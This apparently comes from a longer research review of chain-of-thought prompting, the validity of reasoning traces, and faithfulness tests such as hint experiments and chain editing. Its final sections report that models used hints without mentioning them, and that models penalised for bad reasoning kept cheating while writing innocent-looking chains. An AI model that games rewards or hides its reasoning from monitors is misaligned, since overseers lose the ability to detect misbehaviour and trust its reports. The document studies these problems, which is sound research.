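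Demonstrations lowered the score of Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics. It solved 83.8% of the problems from the question alone and at most 74.2% with demonstrations from the dataset. Pushkin and colleagues think that demonstrations guide a model but also distract it, because it has to adapt to someone else's style and format while solving the problem. On this view, a model that no longer needs the guidance is only distracted. Consistent with this, Mathstral's score barely fell when the demonstrations were its own solutions. *TEMPER* (2026) also found lower scores with demonstrations on GSM8K, where instruction-tuned models averaged 74.9% with them and 80.9% with just an instruction to think step by step.

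Scoring can easily distort these comparisons. Pushkin and colleagues scored the same solutions from Qwen2.5-7B, prompted with one demonstration, in two ways. The model scored 3.0% when they looked for the answer in the dataset's format and 86.9% when they asked it to restate its answer as a number. With more demonstrations, the first score rose to 81.1%, but only because the model was learning where to put its answer.

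Cheng and colleagues go further and say that strong models tend to ignore demonstrations, partly because little of the model's internal attention goes to them. But in their own results, demonstrations clearly affected the answers of at least one model, LLaMA3.1-8B. Although its accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same either way, only 91 of its errors occurred both with and without demonstrations. Another 92 occurred only without them and 91 only with them.

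### Reasoning models

Training, often by reinforcement learning, leads reasoning models to write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek and OpenAI advise against giving their reasoning models chain-of-thought demonstrations. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) tested this advice with good demonstrations in *From Harm to Help*. For each question, they found similar problems with long solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, and showed them to five smaller reasoning models. On AIME 2025, a competition for strong high-school students, one demonstration lowered accuracy by about 6 to 16%, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy fell by 1 to 8%.

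The models sometimes treated a similar demonstration problem as identical to the new one and copied its steps. In other cases they misapplied a rule from the demonstration. For example, after a demonstration that ruled out certain adjacent pairs, a model ruled out all adjacent pairs in a seating problem that forbade only three people in a row. Removing the demonstrations before the model wrote its final answer recovered some but not all of the lost accuracy. *Absurd World* (2026) found a milder effect on problems set in worlds with altered rules, where demonstrations lowered the score of a later version of DeepSeek-R1 from 100% to between 88% and 98%.

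Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025), however, found in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough* that demonstrations helped small reasoning models in most of their tests. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, went from 10.0% to 56.7% on AIME 2024 with a single demonstration. But the 10.0% seems to reflect the set-up more than the model's ability. Without demonstrations, the model wrote phrases such as "Wait" more than 400 times per question on average, compared with fewer than three times with five demonstrations, so it was probably stuck in loops. The prompt was a bare question, and the researchers always took the model's most likely next token, which can encourage repetition. Stopping a loop helps, but it doesn't teach the model to reason, and a better prompt or setting might have done the same.

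### What is left of the puzzle

If valid demonstrations don't improve a model's performance, invalid ones that match them don't either. Valid demonstrations make Mathstral perform worse, so invalid ones that matched them would be equally harmful.

The choice of baseline may also have exaggerated how much of the original gains came from teaching models to reason, because standard prompting encourages a model to answer immediately. Flan-PaLM solved only 21.8% of GSM8K problems with standard prompting, though it could evidently solve nearly two-thirds if it wrote out steps. Much of the benefit Flan-PaLM got from reasoning in the prompt, valid or invalid, may have come from getting it to write out steps before answering.

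The puzzle is still worth studying in models that benefit from demonstrations, such as base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that base models' scores on mathematics problems depend heavily on the quality and length of the demonstrations, and that longer solutions generally work better.

Demonstrations can also help with unfamiliar tasks. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) assigned a fruit to each point of a hidden grid and gave models a list of the fruits along a random walk. The models had to work out which fruit lay two steps to the right of another. Every demonstration used a new arrangement, so the models couldn't copy the answers, but accuracy still rose with more demonstrations. The researchers report improvements in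 nine models from seven families.

The layout of the grid could be recovered from the internal states of three Qwen3 models equally well with or without demonstrations, but erasing this information did more harm when there were demonstrations. So the demonstrations seem to have helped the models use a map they had already built, which is close to Wang and colleagues' idea that demonstrations bring out existing abilities. The demonstrations contained no written reasoning, though, so the experiment doesn't test whether valid reasoning matters. Adding written steps to the demonstrations in a task like this, and then corrupting them, would test current models better than repeating the original experiment on GSM8K.

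## Do these results show that a model's stated reasoning is unfaithful?

These results do not show that a model's stated reasoning is unfaithful. Models do nearly as well after absurd demonstrations as after sensible ones, so the logic in the demonstrations seems to matter little. That leaves open whether the logic in the model's own chain also matters little and the model reaches its answers in some other way.

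The models did not copy the absurd steps and still get the right answers. If they had, this argument would be strong, because we would have good reason to suspect that they worked out their answers outside the chain.

### What the model wrote after invalid demonstrations

Wang and colleagues read chains that text-davinci-002 had generated after the invalid demonstrations. In almost all cases where the answer was correct, the chain reached it through valid steps, and overall the chains looked just like those generated after valid demonstrations. Wang and colleagues give no count for "almost all", but their measure of intermediate results is consistent with this. On GSM8K, text-davinci-003 produced 50.2% of the required intermediate results after invalid demonstrations and 48.4% after valid ones.

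After invalid demonstrations, the model also made much the same mix of mistakes as after valid ones. A model imitating the invalid demonstrations should have made stranger mistakes, such as subtracting a number that was neither given nor calculated. Wang and colleagues could have missed some of these, because they sorted the errors into categories from earlier work on valid demonstrations.

Schaeffer and colleagues scored only final answers, so their results don't show whether Codex's chains were sound. They leave the question of what makes a model write invalid reasoning for later work.

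Neither study measured faithfulness. A model can give sound reasoning that differs from how it actually reached its answer, as Claude did when it explained how it added 36 and 59.

### Correct answers with invalid chains

Better evidence about generated chains comes from problems that a computer can check. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) used iGSM, a set of artificial word problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use.

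In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the gut) and 21 salivary glands, and each salt marsh has 21 manatees, three more than the number of ilea in each manatee. The question is how many organs each marsh has. The problems keep only the remainder after dividing by 23, so the 18 + 21 = 39 organs in each manatee become 16, and the marsh's total of 21 × 16 becomes 14. The problem also includes a sentence about walruses, which is there only as a distraction.

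The researchers trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations, using only valid chains with no unnecessary steps. On new problems with 15 operations, the model answered 98.8% correctly, and only 0.5% of those correct answers had an invalid chain. On problems with 23 operations, it answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of the correct answers had an invalid chain. Training for twice as long barely changed this.

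A correct answer was therefore much weaker evidence of a valid chain on problems longer than those in training. Many of the faults would also be hard to spot. Of the 750 invalid chains with correct answers at 23 operations, just over half had no errors in format or arithmetic. The program found the faults in these chains only by comparing each chain with its problem. Usually, a step had used the wrong quantity.

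But most of these chains were still largely sensible. In 234 of the 750, the wrong quantity happened to have the same value as the right one, and in another 119 a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. Zeros are common in these problems, and one wrong step is enough to make a long chain invalid. The 31.6% figure may therefore not apply to ordinary mathematics, where fewer errors are harmless.

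These slips also show why validity and faithfulness need separate tests. In one chain, the model should have added 7 to the number of organs in an owl, but it added 7 to the number of cells. Both numbers were 0, so the mistake didn't change the answer. If the model did use the number of cells, the chain is faithful even though the step is invalid.

### Training on bad reasoning

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on bad chains. Unlike a prompt, training changes a model's weights, and a model trained from scratch hasn't already learned sound reasoning that it could use instead. Each of these models was trained on about 51 million problems, while the prompt for text-davinci-002 contained eight invalid arithmetic demonstrations.

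In some training sets, the researchers scrambled the opening sentences of every chain and left the rest intact. In another, they gave each problem a chain from a different problem. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training chains | Up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
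| First 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| All sentences scrambled | 66.6 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Swapped between problems | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No chain | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The models learned to write the kind of chain they had seen, so those that had seen scrambled or swapped chains never wrote a valid one. With 30% of the sentences scrambled, the model still solved 74.9% of problems with 15 operations, compared with 24.7% for a model that wrote no chain. A chain can therefore be useful without being a valid derivation. But the scrambled part still contained the right names and numbers, and the later steps were readable, so the chain kept some of its meaning.

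The swapped chains are a different case. With them, the model scored 81.7%, lower than the 87.6% for no chain. The model could answer short problems without written steps, and it still did so while writing irrelevant ones. It solved nearly every problem of up to four operations but only 30% of those with eleven. Beyond 15 operations, it did little better than the 15% or so it could have scored by always answering 0.

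One of these problems asks how many bones a shark has, and the answer is 11. The model wrote a chain about canned peas and chicken wings in which every quantity was 0, then answered 11. It can't have got the answer from that chain. According to the tempting argument, the same thing happens after invalid demonstrations, but here it took millions of mismatched examples to produce it.

Training data can also explain features that look like signs of planning. Earlier researchers were impressed that models trained on iGSM computed only the quantities they needed. When Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on chains that computed everything, only 40% of its chains for 15-operation problems were free of unnecessary steps, compared with 99.9% for the original model.

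They then gave the original model familiar-looking problems but asked about a different quantity. On problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct answers with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, and most of those steps led towards the quantity in the original question. They conclude that brevity isn't good evidence of planning. But over 96% of the model's correct answers still had no unnecessary steps, so it was responding to the new question most of the time.

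Puduppully and colleagues did not measure faithfulness, and they say that a model may have done useful reasoning internally even when the chain is invalid. They also warn against extrapolating directly from small models and artificial problems to the most capable systems.

### Mazes, long solutions and reinforcement learning

Training on chains taken from other mazes greatly improved models' ability to solve mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths, using chains that recorded the steps of a standard search algorithm. On one type of maze, a model trained on solutions alone solved 10.0%, one trained on correct chains solved 79.9%, and one trained on chains from other mazes solved 83.3%.

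It isn't clear why irrelevant chains helped so much here but not in iGSM. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern matters more than correct meaning, because accuracy dropped when they swapped only some of the chains. Puduppully and colleagues point out that their harder arithmetic problems required more steps in sequence, while the new mazes changed the layout within a grid of the same size. This difference could explain why swapped chains failed on the longer problems but worked on unfamiliar mazes.

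The content of the chains mattered more when Li, Cao and colleagues trained an already capable model in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025). They fine-tuned (further trained) Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long solutions by another model, which raised its average score on four mathematics tests from 56.7% to 66.3%. Training on solutions that reached wrong answers raised the score to 63.1%, about 67% of that gain. Training on solutions with 70% of the digits replaced at random raised it to 62.0%, about 55% of the gain.

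When Li and colleagues shuffled all the steps in the solutions, the gain disappeared entirely and the model scored 56.1%. When they replaced every digit at random, the score fell to 2.7%. Their conclusion that structure matters and content has little effect fits the earlier finding that demonstrations need to be coherent, but the digit result shows that it is too strong as a general rule.

Further training can undo some of this damage. In *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on GSM8K solutions containing realistic errors. They counted a problem as solved if either of two attempts was correct. Accuracy was 43.61% after training on correct solutions, but averaged 13.80% when every solution was corrupt. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers, accuracy rose to about 60% in both cases.

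Fine-tuning on just eight three-line examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, still gave a model a good starting point for reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, it reached 69.30%, compared with 35.00% for a model that had skipped the fine-tuning. Misra and colleagues think that fine-tuning mainly taught the format and reinforcement learning taught the reasoning. They tested only one small model on one dataset.

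These results are based on final answers, so we can't assume that the chains became valid again. In the maze experiments, reinforcement learning raised one model's accuracy on its usual mazes from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of its correct answers with valid chains fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The other model's chains stayed about 98% valid on its own type of maze. If training rewards only the answer, nothing in the reward keeps the chain valid.

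### Direct tests of faithfulness

To test faithfulness directly, researchers can add something to the prompt that influences the answer and see whether the chain mentions it. Turpin and colleagues (2023) did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by arranging the demonstrations so that the answer was always option (A). This pattern swayed the models towards (A), but their chains did not mention it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models can also use hints without mentioning them.

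These experiments are much better evidence of unfaithfulness than the ones with invalid demonstrations, because they identify a real influence that the chain of thought leaves out. They also don't depend on bad logic, since a valid demonstration can still be part of a misleading pattern of answers.

In another common test, researchers edit a finished chain and give it back to the model. If an error in a step changes the answer, they infer that the step mattered. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) found a serious problem with this method. Many chains end with a line such as "The answer is 24", and a model can simply copy it.

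When Garcia corrupted the last third of GSM8K chains, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B fell from 97% to 21%. Corrupting the first or middle third did not lower it. Most of the drop seems to have depended on the answer line rather than the last reasoning steps. When Garcia removed the answer line and kept the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy only from 96% to 92%.

Garcia also combined good and bad reasoning with right and wrong answer lines. Qwen2.5-3B was correct 95% of the time when bad reasoning ended in the right answer, but only 40% of the time when good reasoning ended in the wrong one. Only much larger models were harder to mislead. With good reasoning and a wrong answer line, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 gave it 30% of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B gave it only 1% of the time. Size may not explain the whole difference, because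 Qwen2.5-7B was given a more forceful version of the wrong answer.

A model that copies the last line of a finished chain may still have needed the earlier steps to work out the answer when it wrote them. Garcia found that models generating a chain had settled on an answer early in fewer than 5% of cases. An editing test that ignores the answer line could make a chain look irrelevant even though the model had needed it.

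### Should we read chains as thoughts?

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that users can't rely on a model's chain of thought to judge its answer, and recommend checking the answer itself. They think words like "aha" and "wait" in a chain may only imitate human writing. In an experiment by some of the same researchers, showing people a model's reasoning or a summary of it made them trust its answers more, whether or not the answers were correct.

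Kambhampati and colleagues' warning to users is convincing, but some of their evidence comes from models that researchers trained on irrelevant or incorrect chains. These models show that a chain can help without making sense to a reader, though not how often this happens in models with ordinary training. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that people may be able to interpret some passages as reasoning, but they think this may be accidental. They don't object to research on how chains help the model.

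Korbak and colleagues (2025) are more hopeful in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which presents chains as an imperfect but valuable way to watch for misbehaviour. Puduppully and colleagues explain that this view depends on developers training chains to be useful for reaching the answer, not to look a particular way. They cite work by Baker and colleagues in which models penalised for bad reasoning kept cheating but wrote innocent-looking chains. They also cite Emmons and colleagues, who found that models struggle to evade monitoring on tasks they can't do without writing out steps.

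The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they want chains for different purposes. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the reasoning to support it, but someone looking for signs of cheating can learn a lot from a chain that contains a plan to cheat, even if half its arithmetic is wrong. A chain with nothing suspicious in it is less informative, since models can leave out what influenced them. Puduppully and colleagues add that chains that seem reliable on familiar tasks may not be reliable on harder ones, so overseers need to test them there too.
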